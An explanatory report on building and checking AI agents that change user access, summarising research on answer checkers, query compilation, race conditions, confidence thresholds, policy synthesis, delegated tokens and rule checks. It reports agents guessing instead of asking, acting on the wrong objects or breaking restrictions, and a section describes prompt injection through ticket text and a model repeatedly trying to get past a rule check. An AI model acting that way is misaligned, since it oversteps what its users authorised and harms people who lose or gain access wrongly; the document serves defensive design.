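The study is indirect evidence about access questions, because it measured a choice between conflicting goals, not whether an answer was true. But it suggests how a team of access agents could go wrong. One agent may write the query, another check its syntax and a third draft the removals, while none compares the final list with the directory. One of them should be explicitly assigned that comparison.

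### Planted errors and real ones

Developers can test a checker by inserting known errors into correct answers and counting how many it catches. Venkat and Anjali tested a confidence score from the company they founded this way. The score combines agreement between samples with checks on the query and the written reply. Depending on the score, the system shows the answer, shows it with a warning, or withholds it.

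The test included eight kinds of planted error, 60 of each. Ordinary code checked for four kinds: a table that does not exist, a join between columns that barely match, a placeholder code treated as a real value, and a number that does not appear in the returned data. The system withheld all 240 of these answers. An AI judge looked for the other four kinds, and the system withheld 90% of the answers with a wrong time window, 75% of those with a wrong calculation, 75% of those that answered a different question, and 70% of the partial answers. These rates somewhat overstate how well the checker detects errors, because it had also withheld between a third and two fifths of the same answers before they were altered.

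The system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers GPT-5.1 actually gave on BIRD, and it also withheld 35.7% of the correct ones. The planted errors matched the list of faults the checker was built to find, whereas a real wrong answer often uses existing tables and sound joins but answers the wrong question. The system caught partial answers least often, and the faulty payroll query produces a partial answer.

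Many of the false alarms came from commentary the data did not support. The agent had been told to enrich its answers, and these remarks counted against the whole answer in the score even when the main result was right. Venkat and Anjali wrote a simpler rule based mainly on agreement and finalised it before testing it on Spider. The share of correct answers withheld fell from 49% to 8.8%, but the share of wrong answers withheld also fell, from 54.8% to 35.6%.

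Answers that the new rule passed without a warning were right 95.7% of the time, only about three points above the average for all answers. The labels came from another OpenAI model, and people checked only ten of them. The large gap between planted and real errors is still a good reason to ask a vendor whether its detection rate is for planted errors or real ones.

### Building the query from approved definitions

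All the checks so far examine a query the model was free to write, but another approach restricts what it can write. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tested a system in which the model interprets the question but never writes SQL.

The model first marks the relevant phrases in the question. Software matches these to a list of approved business terms and finds the permitted ways of connecting them in the database. The model chooses from those options, and ordinary code checks the choice and builds the query. In the insurance database that Ai used, a single table links people to policies as holders, selling agents or underwriters. A model writing SQL could omit the condition that specifies which relationship is meant, but here the code adds it.

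Ai compared this system with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writing SQL directly from a description of the tables. Each system answered 38 questions three times. The restricted system answered 37 questions correctly on all three attempts, while direct SQL did so for 21. Over 114 attempts, the restricted system refused once and gave no wrong answers. Direct SQL never refused, but it gave 29 wrong answers and seven that matched the data, apparently by coincidence.

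The comparison favours the restricted system. Ai developed it while looking at the benchmark questions and removed six of the original 44 after seeing the results. With all 44 included, the score was 38 to 22. The restricted system also received the approved definitions and could retry after a refusal, while the other had neither advantage. Some of the gain probably came from the definitions, since Sola's agent also improved when it received a better description of its data.

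For the payroll, an approved definition of "can administer" would cover direct holders, nested groups and eligible roles. A definition of "unused" would name the log and the kind of activity that counts. Someone has to write these definitions and keep them current. An omission would affect every answer that uses the definition, but the company could correct it in one place. The model could still choose the wrong approved definition, such as one that counts network sign-ins instead of payroll activity.

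### Reading the live system again

An answer can be correct when the agent gives it and wrong by the time anyone acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. If the agent lists dormant payroll administrators at 10 a.m. and the removals run at 3 p.m., someone on the list may have run payroll at noon and would no longer count as dormant.

Even if software reads the system again just before a change, another program can alter the data before the change is made. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this kind of check on sixteen operations, including granting or revoking a role and disabling an account. In one version, the software checked the current data and then made the change as a separate step. When another program altered the data between those steps, 45.5% of the trials ended in an unsafe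 change, the same rate as with no check.

The researchers deliberately forced the other program into that gap, so 45.5% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. A fresh reading still helps a great deal, because it can shrink a five-hour gap to a fraction of a second. To close the gap completely, the database has to test the condition as part of the change itself:

```sql
DELETE FROM role_assignments
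WHERE holder = 'j.doe'
  AND role = 'Payroll Administrator'
  AND is_protected = FALSE;
```

If someone marks J. Doe's assignment as protected just before this command runs, the command deletes nothing. Conditions of this kind prevented every unsafe change in the 3,520 scripted trials of the planned risks, but did not prevent any of five other hazards that they did not cover.

Another method gives each record a version number and blocks the agent's action if the number has changed since the agent read it. This was equally safe on the planned risks, but it also blocked the action in 80% of trials where the intervening event was harmless, such as an update to an audit field. The harness should record the version itself, because one small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different version from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, which let some unsafe changes through.

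The payroll condition is harder to enforce than the one in the example. A person's latest use is recorded in a log, possibly on a different system, so a condition on the role assignment cannot detect a new entry. Zheng and colleagues note that checking data stored elsewhere requires coordinating with whatever writes it. Without that coordination, the harness can reread the log just before each removal, which leaves a small risk.

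### When to refuse and when to act alone

An agent can also decline to answer or pass the case to a person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Guessing can only help a model's score under such scoring, but an access agent that guesses wrong can lock someone out.

The sensible point at which to stop depends on what is at stake. Suppose a correct action brings a benefit B, a wrong one causes a loss L, and doing nothing brings neither. If the action has a probability p of being right, the average result of acting is pB − (1 − p)L. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(B + L) > L, so the agent should act without a person only if

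**p > L / (B + L)**

If a wrong removal does 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the confidence threshold for removing access is 49/50, or 98%. If the person can easily get the access back and the harm is only four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%. One payroll request can therefore need different thresholds for different accounts. For the emergency account, the harm from a wrong removal is so large that no realistic level of confidence would be enough.

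Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule for testing models. Testers would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated target, and would set the penalty for errors to match. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train models to adjust their refusals to such a target. An earlier method had failed to make models behave differently at different targets.

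The formula compares acting with doing nothing. If a person would otherwise review the case and decide correctly, at a cost c smaller than B, the threshold rises to 1 − c/(B + L). With a benefit of 1, a loss of 49 and a review cost of 0.2, the agent would need to be 99.6% sure. But people make mistakes when they approve requests, which lowers the threshold again.

The threshold also applies to each removal separately. If each of the five payroll removals has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 90%.

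All of this depends on p being calibrated, which means that about 98% of the actions the agent rates at 98% are correct. Suppose a correct action gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 49. An agent that reports 98% but is right only 90% of the time appears to break even, but it loses 4 units per action on average. A score can have a high AUROC and still be miscalibrated, because AUROC measures only how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

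A model's stated confidence is a poor estimate of p. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, 87% of the proposals fell in the highest confidence band, and confidence barely distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. The models were small, but a larger model would not necessarily do better, because the agent could not see changes made after it read the data. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after their initial training but can become less so during the later training that turns them into assistants.

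Designed scores can be just as misleading. On BIRD, answers that Venkat and Anjali's original score placed between 0.9 and 1 were right 84.4% of the time, and those between 0.7 and 0.8 only 36.5%. Answers at exactly 0.59 were right 70.4% of the time, because a single failed check had lowered many correct answers to that value. A company that read the score as a probability would have trusted the answers between 0.7 and 0.8 more than the more accurate ones at 0.59.

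Calibration requires past answers that someone has checked. Richardson fitted the combined GPT-4o and Claude score to such answers, and its average gap from the true rate of correct answers fell to about three percentage points. That is good for many purposes but too coarse for a 98% threshold, which allows only two points of error.

It also takes many cases to confirm that an agent meets a high threshold. To be 95% confident that an agent is right at least 98% of the time, a company would need to check 149 independent actions and find no errors. Ai's system gave 113 right answers and no wrong ones, which is too few, and the answers were not independent because they came from repeated attempts at the same 38 questions.

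## Turning a request into an exact change

Suppose the payroll agent has found the five identities that should lose access, and someone has checked the list. The directory can't carry out an instruction as loose as "remove", so the agent has to turn the administrator's words into exact commands that specify the identity, the role or group, and the operation. Together, these commands make up the proposed change.

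### What a request leaves out

*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) discusses a typical help-desk request, "I need access to our GitLab". GitLab is a service where programmers store and share code, and a university may run several GitLab servers. A reader must know who is writing and which department they belong to in order to tell which server "our" refers to. The request also leaves open whether the access should work from any device or only from an office computer, and when it should end.

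An agent can look up the requester's department in the directory. But no database records how long the person will need GitLab, so the agent has to ask or the company has to set a default.

Wessner and colleagues interviewed security experts and network staff at three universities and studied 100 real help-desk requests about access. They found that most users' requests were vague when read without context. In response, they designed a system in which a language model interprets the request but doesn't change the access rules.

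### From a sentence to a rule

The model receives the request and a knowledge base of the organisation's users, roles, devices and services. It returns an intent, made up of a selector and a decision. The selector, written σ = (S₁, …, Sₙ), has one condition for each attribute of an access attempt, such as the user, the service or the network port. It matches an attempt only if every condition is true. The decision δ is 1 to allow the matching attempts and 0 to deny them.

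In the paper's main example, user 101 from the Internet of Things (IoT) lab writes, "I need to do experiments with the robot arm." The knowledge base contains a service called Robot Arm Controller, number 107, which runs on port 8000. The model returns the decision to allow and a selector with user 101, service 107, port 8000 and the network protocol TCP.

Ordinary code then works out which lists need to change. Each department has a list of selectors for permitted outgoing connections and another for incoming ones. A connection works only if it matches the outgoing list of the user's department and the incoming list of the service's department. The IoT lab already lets user 101 connect to anything, so its outgoing list stays the same. The robotics lab admits only user 42 to the controller, so the code proposes adding the new selector to its incoming list. The owner of that list then accepts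 or rejects the addition.

The code follows a short algorithm for each list:

- **To allow access**, it checks whether an existing selector already covers the new one. If none does, it adds the new selector and deletes any that have become redundant.
- **To deny access**, it finds every existing selector that overlaps with the new one and replaces it with selectors for whatever remains.

Suppose a later intent denies exactly the connection that user 101 gained. The code deletes the robotics lab's new entry. It also replaces the entry "user 101 may connect to anything" in the IoT lab's list with three permissions: every service except 107, service 107 on every port except 8000, and service 107 on port 8000 with every protocol except TCP. Together they permit everything the old entry did except the denied connection.

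This division of labour simplifies the model's task, because the model doesn't need the current rules. It also limits the damage from a mistake, since one intent can change at most two lists. Wessner and colleagues give the final decision to the owners because the robotics lab's administrator, for example, knows better than a central IT team whether user 101 should use the robot arm. But the code will also process a wrong intent, so if the model picks the wrong service, that service's owner is the only remaining check.

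### How often the translation is right

Wessner and colleagues built a test called NLACBench to measure the model's part. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, generated a fictional university with 50 departments, 1,007 users, 1,013 devices and 571 services. Five network experts who had not helped design the system wrote 50 scenarios set in this university. Each scenario appears at three levels of abstraction and in three writing styles, for a total of 450 requests.

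At the lowest level of abstraction, the request gives the numbers of the user and the service. At the middle level, it uses names or phrases such as "our gitlab server", which the model must look up. At the highest level, it only implies the change, as in "gitlab is not working". An answer counted as correct only if the whole intent matched the expected one, including any restriction on devices.

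The researchers tested 17 models with data from five departments. Overall accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%.

| Model | Numbers given | Names to look up | Change implied | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% | 78.7% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 84.0% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 45.3% |
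| Falcon3 10B | 52.7% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 24.2% |

Polite openings and distracting sentences made no significant difference. The weaker models could usually copy numbers into the right fields but often failed to work out who or what a request referred to. Even GPT-4.1 got about one request in 32 wrong.

The researchers then enlarged the university from 252 users, devices and services to as many as 2,591. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 did about as well as before, but Llama 3.3 fell from 83% to below 20%. To help Llama 3.3, the researchers added a search step that finds the users, devices and services whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request. The step also adds anything directly linked to them, such as the device that hosts a service, because models made mistakes in early trials when such links were missing.

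With only this selection to read, Llama 3.3 stayed above 80% in the large university. The two stronger models gained one or two percentage points, and the best result was 98.7%. The search also cut GPT-4.1's cost to 2.9% of the original. But the researchers chose the size of the selection so that it always contained the right user and service for these same 450 requests, so the search could miss the right user or service in another organisation.

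The method also suits requests about one person better than requests about a group. The search returned the 26 most similar users, but the payroll request needs every holder of the role, including those whose descriptions don't resemble the request. Finding all of them requires an ordinary database query.

#### Two different mistakes

Wessner and colleagues examined one scenario more closely because at least one of the two best models repeatedly got it wrong. In it, a technician needs to connect from his PC to the deployment server, the machine that receives finished programs. Each model translated two wordings of the request 100 times.

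In the direct wording, the request was to give a named technician access from his PC to the server for code deployment. GPT-4.1 was right in 99% of runs and Qwen3.5 in only 20%. In 73% of runs, Qwen3.5 chose another server that accepted the same type of connection. In the indirect wording, the request was a statement that a lab technician had written programs on his PC and wanted to move them to the deployment server. Qwen3.5 was right in 78% of these runs and GPT-4.1 in 38%. In 60%, GPT-4.1 found the right person and server but left out the restriction to the technician's PC.

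Both mistakes are silent errors. The first opens a server that nobody asked for, and the second lets the technician connect from any device. That is more access than the task needs, although the indirect wording arguably never asked for a restriction, since it mentions the PC only as the place where the programs are. Because the two models have different weaknesses, comparing their answers may help, as in the earlier studies of database queries, but Wessner and colleagues did not test this.

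Most of the tested models now have stronger successors, so the scores probably understate what a current model can do. But the test is easier than real work in some ways. The data are synthetic and resemble a university's, the knowledge base is complete, and each intent concerns one user or service and one target. Wessner and colleagues left out malicious requests and requests with no solution, so a model never needed to reply that it lacked information.

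### Guessing instead of asking

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when information is missing. It covers 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. The 2,208 instructions for these tasks vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect other people.

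Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Agents acted on the wrong object mainly because instructions described the target vaguely, for example as "the old one". They were only slightly less willing to act when there were signs that the system was shared or in live use. The researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague and switched off confirmation prompts, so ordinary use should produce fewer such errors.

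In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks, one of which was to set permissions on a directory. When the goal was unclear or missing, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When a restriction was unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the restriction fell by 73 points.

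Part of that drop was unavoidable, because in some versions the agents had no way of knowing about the restriction. A payroll agent that nobody has told about the emergency account is in the same position. Huang and colleagues estimated that if the agents had received full answers to the questions they did ask, they would have finished more tasks but still broken most of the same restrictions. Letting the agent ask questions therefore doesn't replace a list of protected accounts.

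Some models ask users for missing information much more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through their actions. By then, an access agent may already have removed some people's access.

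Newer models don't reliably ask either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave requirements unsaid. On tasks that called for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Across all models, only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. On tasks that called for action, the agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review first, but in 16% when the user told them to act. An administrator can therefore make an agent more likely to ask by adding "show me the changes first" to the request.

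Some agents notice a problem only after they have acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should hold back on. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In one kind of failure, an agent cancelled a flight and objected only after finding that it could not book the replacement.

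Ordinary code can stop the process when a detail is missing. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system from Apple that turns written access rules into code. If the system can't identify the person, the action or the resource, it halts and reports what is missing. An access agent's harness could do the same when a required field is empty or when two GitLab servers fit the description.

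However, a strict check can reject too many requests. In a later test, the system rejected 166 of 372 statements for lacking one of these details, although the dataset's annotations included all three for every statement. An agent that rejected requests this often would send many users back to the help desk.

### When the model writes the whole policy

NLAC's model returns one small intent, but a model can also write or rewrite an entire access policy. In Amazon's cloud, a policy is a structured document that lists who may perform which actions on which resources, and under what conditions. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write such policies from three kinds of instruction.

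First they gave it 100 lists of specific access attempts, each marked as allowed or denied. It produced 100 valid policies, which on average correctly allowed or denied 83.82% of the listed attempts. Then they gave it loose descriptions of 47 existing policies. Most of the resulting policies were incomparable with the originals, meaning that the new policy and the original each allowed something the other denied. Finally they described the same 47 policies in a rigid format, with lines such as "ALLOW user:alice READ" followed by the resource. Most of the results were much more precise, but someone who can write such lines has already done much of the translation.

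In *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) had models repair policies instead. They collected 282 faulty policies from a forum where Amazon's customers ask for help, and generated 10 to 50 sample access attempts for each, labeled with the correct decisions. One version of the system gave the model only the policy and the samples. The other first used a solver, a program that analyzes logical formulas, to find which statement in the policy caused each wrong decision. The model had up to five tries. A repair counted as complete if the repaired policy decided every sample correctly.

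| Sample attempts | Complete repairs, model alone | Complete repairs, faults located first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

Locating the fault helped a lot with small repairs but hardly at all with the largest ones. The model was CodeLlama 7B, a small one from 2023, so a current model should handle longer lists. In some failed repairs, CodeLlama dropped a restriction to certain network addresses or replaced the real user with an invented one. Passing the samples didn't guarantee correct decisions elsewhere. In a separate test, policies repaired with the solver's help decided 84.9% of similar but unseen attempts correctly.

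In *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote policies for 228 software projects from the projects' code, comments and documentation. The models corrected their policies using error messages from each policy language's validator, which checks that a policy is well formed. At least 99% of the final policies were valid, while between 40.6% and 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed validation, some of them only because a configuration file was missing.

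Valid policies did not always produce the right decisions. Two other models wrote test cases from the same material, and the policies agreed with 98.2% to 99.6% of them in the OpenFGA language, 82.0% to 86.5% in Cedar, and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. Most OpenFGA cases depended on no more than one condition, while over a third of those in the other two languages depended on six or more. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the test cases, which human reviewers found in 3% to 8% of a sample.

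A common problem is losing conditions that were in the request. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes how a direct prompt can turn "the assigned nurse" into every nurse, or drop a phrase such as "for their team". The paper compares prompting Claude once with a process that first extracts the person, action, resource and conditions, then writes the code and tests it. Both methods produced code for 77 statements. The longer process's code passed all the tests for 90.9% of them, and the single prompt's code for 74.0%. Five statements limited people to their own records, and the single prompt kept that limit in two of them, while the longer process kept it in all five.

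*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes the design most similar to NLAC's. A language model fills in a fixed template, and ordinary code builds the policy from it. On 714 sentences from software requirements, the resulting rules matched the sentence's meaning 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.5% when the same model wrote the rules directly. The researchers marked the results themselves with a language model's help, without seeing which system had produced each one.

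They also tested a way to catch rules that are valid but wrong. Code turns each rule back into an English sentence, and the model judges in a separate call whether the original text states it. This flagged 10.5% of the sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors, so about a third of the flagged sentences were wrong. Checks of the policy's structure alone had caught only 9.2% of errors in which a rule covered too much, such as a patient's whole record instead of an identification number.

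A condition can also disappear after the model has recorded it correctly. The software that enforced the policies in this study could not check conditions, so 98 of 715 permissions would have applied at all times. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving such permissions out and letting the application check them. An end date on GitLab access could be lost in the same way if the target system has no field for one.

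### Several ways to remove five people

The payroll administrator's sentence is less ambiguous than "our GitLab", but "remove" can still mean several things. For the two dormant direct holders, the agent could delete the role assignment or make the role eligible instead of active. For the dormant eligible user, it has to delete the eligibility, because the role is already inactive and deactivating it would do nothing.

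The two dormant group members are harder. As in the earlier example, suppose the payroll role reaches them through Night Support, a group inside Finance Systems. Finance Systems has no other members, and the other three people in Night Support use the role regularly. The agent then has at least five options:

| Change | Who loses payroll access | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Take the two dormant members out of Night Support | The two | They lose everything else that Night Support gives them |
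| Take Night Support out of Finance Systems | All five | All five lose everything else that Finance Systems gives them |
| Take the payroll role away from Finance Systems | All five | None on other systems |
| Give the three active members the role directly, then take it away from Finance Systems | The two | New members of Night Support no longer receive the role automatically |
| Add an exception that denies payroll access to the two | The two | Somebody must maintain the exception, if the system allows one at all |

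The first option takes only two commands, but if Night Support also lets its members restart servers, two people may discover during a night shift that they can't do their jobs. The fourth option avoids this, but it requires the agent to grant privileged access three times to fulfil a request to remove it. The exception is closest to what NLAC's algorithm does when it removes one connection from a broader permission.

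The first, fourth and fifth options all leave the same eleven identities with payroll access. A check that only lists the payroll administrators afterwards can't tell them apart, so the proposed change has to state the method as well as the result. For one of the two group members, the first option might look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "remove_group_member",
  "identity_id": "u-2041",
  "group_id": "night-support",
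  "purpose": "remove unused payroll access",
  "last_payroll_use": "2026-08-14",
  "also_loses": ["restart servers", "view shift calendar"]
}
```

Ordinary code should fill in the last field by comparing the person's effective access before and after the change, since a model could leave something out. Here the field lists two permissions the administrator never mentioned, so the agent has good reason to ask which option they want.

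## The agent's permissions and the rules that check each action

The proposed change now names a person, a group and an operation. Whether the agent can make the change depends on whose permissions it uses to send the command and on the rules that ordinary code applies before the command reaches the directory.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent can have its own standing account. The company creates an account called payroll-agent with permission to change roles and groups, and the harness uses it for every request. This suits jobs that run overnight, when nobody is signed in. But the account needs enough permissions for the most demanding request, and it keeps them during all the others. It is also one more privileged identity to review. If payroll-agent can assign the payroll role to anyone, it can assign the role to itself, which in effect makes it a seventeenth administrator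 of the payroll database.

With delegated authority, the agent instead acts with the rights of the person asking. Microsoft's read-only server for outside agents works this way. Administrators have broad rights, so an agent that acts with all of them can do anything the administrator can. A safer design also limits the agent's own permissions and allows an action only if both the person and the agent have permission for it. An administrator who can reset passwords could then use the payroll agent to remove group members but not to reset anyone's password.

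An agent with a standing account is exposed to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own permissions to do something for a user who lacks the right to do it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it stored usage statistics. A user who could not directly change the billing file in that directory told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

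Suppose an employee in Night Support asks the payroll agent to restore their payroll access. The directory carries out the agent's command because payroll-agent has permission to assign the role. The command doesn't show who asked for the change. If the agent had used the employee's own rights, the directory would have refused.

### A token that names the user and the agent

Systems usually check delegated rights through tokens. A token is a signed pass that a program presents with each request. The receiving system checks the signature instead of asking for a password. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing tokens. It is the main way that MCP authorises agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

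An extension from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets an agent obtain a token that names both the user and itself:

1. The administrator signs in, and the harness receives a token that identifies her.
2. The harness sends this token to the company's authorisation server, along with a second token that identifies the agent. It also states which system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there.
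3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this person.
4. The server returns a new token, which can have narrower permissions and a short life.

For the payroll request, the main fields of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "m.rossi",
  "act": { "sub": "payroll-agent" },
  "aud": "company-directory",
  "scope": "remove_group_member",
  "exp": 1796119500
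}
```

The first field names the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` names the agent. The other fields give the system that should accept the token, the permitted operation and the expiry time. The expiry time is in seconds since the start of 1970 and here is 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026.

The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user. The directory then cannot distinguish a command the administrator sent from one the agent sent for her. If the payroll agent passes the job to a second agent, the token can list both. But under the standard, of the agents listed, only the current one counts in the access decision, and earlier ones are listed only for information.

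Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires, which is a good reason to give tokens short lifetimes. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

Products do not always distinguish agents from people. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a preview service, lets an agent act under an agent identity or through a user account made for it. As of April 2026, the audit logs did not distinguish agents from other identities, which Microsoft listed as a known issue. The logs recorded actions by an agent identity as those of ordinary software, and actions through an agent's user account as those of a user. To find which entries came from agents, an administrator had to look up each identifier or match the entries with the sign-in logs.

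### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is still working on guidance for these problems. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to link an agent's identity to the person who authorised it. They also asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Their candidate standards include OAuth and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems.

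The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Two posts followed. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need the same identity foundation as people and other software. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles. As Biometric Update summarizes them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. People should intervene when the stakes rise, and the rules on what an agent may do should stay separate from the agent's decisions about what to try.

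NIST addresses the confused deputy problem by combining four of these ideas: delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, which give the same result for the same input. The agency acknowledges that current standards and products do not yet satisfy every principle. In mid-November 2026, the project page of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to follow. (The page uses "SI", for super intelligence, which US federal agencies now use in place of "AI".) The final product will be a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratory. Until it is published, a company can use the principles as a checklist for vendors but cannot ask them to comply with the guide.

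### Instructions hidden in the data

An access agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as ticket descriptions, comments, job titles and group descriptions. Prompt injection occurs when the agent mistakes text in this data for instructions. This can happen because a language model receives the administrator's request and the ticket's contents as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow.

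Delegation does not prevent text in a ticket from leading the agent to add someone to Finance Systems. The token still correctly names the administrator, who has the right to make that change, but the agent is acting as a confused deputy for whoever wrote the ticket.

Models differ widely in how often they follow planted instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of 27 models. The 12 cheaper models, which companies might choose for high volumes of routine requests, attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o-mini attempted it in every trial, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The tests counted attempts in a sandbox, not successful break-ins, and all the test cases came from one author. A better model lowers the risk, but a company that relies on the model alone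 is assuming that its tests resemble the requests the agent will receive.

Developers often write security rules into the model's instructions, for example "never remove a protected account". The model can break such a rule unless code enforces it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

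### A rule check, step by step

A rule check puts ordinary code between the model and the directory. The model can propose any tool call it likes, but the harness runs the call only if it passes. Take the call from the previous section, which would remove identity u-2041 from Night Support, and suppose it arrives with the administrator's delegated token:

| Step | What the code tests | Result for this call |
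|---|---|---|
| Tool | Is `remove_group_member` on the agent's list of permitted tools? | Yes |
| Arguments | Do the person and the group exist, and is neither of them protected? | Yes |
| Requester's rights | Do both the administrator and the agent have permission for this change? | Yes |
| Separation of duties | Would anyone end up with two permissions that company policy keeps apart? | No |
| Decision | Allow, block or escalate to a person? | Escalate, because u-2041 would also lose two other permissions |

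If the call had named the emergency account, the code would have blocked it at the second step. If the removal had affected only payroll access, the code could have allowed it, although the company might still require someone's approval.

The fourth test matters mainly for grants, because removing a permission cannot normally give anyone a forbidden combination. It would block a request to give the payroll role to someone who can already release salary payments. The code can also stop administrators from granting access to themselves by comparing the recipient with the person named in the token.

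The order of the tests matters less than what happens when no rule fits. A safe check blocks any call that no rule allows, and any call for which the check itself fails. Mellafe Zuvic found a mistake of this kind in an early version of ScopeGate, a rule check written for the same study. ScopeGate was meant to stop payments above a ceiling, but it let through an amount whose value was "not a number". Every ordinary size comparison with that value is false, so the amount never counted as greater than the ceiling. The corrected version requires the amount to be a real number between zero and the ceiling.

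An access rule can fail in the same way when data is missing. Suppose a rule blocks the removal of someone's payroll access if they last used it fewer than 90 days ago. If a gap in the log leaves that date missing, the condition may never be true and the removal goes through. The rule should instead allow removal only if there is a valid last-use date at least 90 days in the past, with a separate procedure for people who have never used their access.

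The facts the rules use must also come from a source the model cannot influence. The proposed change in the previous section includes a field for when the person last used payroll, but the code should look up that date itself. Mellafe Zuvic applies this requirement to every list and limit in the policy, even those that developers prepare in advance. If a model compiled the list of protected accounts, the text that misled it about the call could also have misled it about the list.

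### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are ready-made harness software. Shah and Kathrotia cite a June 2026 audit by Mellafe Zuvic of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers choose which tools the agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised.

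The frameworks may check that a value has the right form, such as text where the tool expects text. This catches a missing group name but not the wrong group. An agent with a general tool for removing group members could therefore try to remove any member from any group, and the framework would forward the call. Only the directory's own permissions could then block the removal, and they would block very little if the agent used a powerful standing account.

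To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an unknown account. LangChain ran it against a mock payment system. ScopeGate blocked the same call because the account was not on the approved list. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, such as altered spellings and invalid amounts. In 40 more rounds, a model received the reasons for each refusal and tried again. ScopeGate blocked all 29 of the model's unauthorised attempts.

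One researcher built the check and chose the tests, so the results show that the approach can work but don't rule out ways around it. The audit also covered only public code, and Stripe may apply further checks on its own servers. Developers can add a rule check to any of the three frameworks, but a company that builds an access agent needs to confirm that its agent has one.

### Rules for one task at a time

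A fixed policy has to permit everything the agent might need. When the administrator wants to remove two people from one group, the agent may still have permission to remove anyone from any group. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that writes a narrower policy for each task.

A language model reads the user's request and drafts rules about tools and their arguments. For the two dormant group members, a rule might be:

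```text
allow remove_group_member
when group_id == "night-support"
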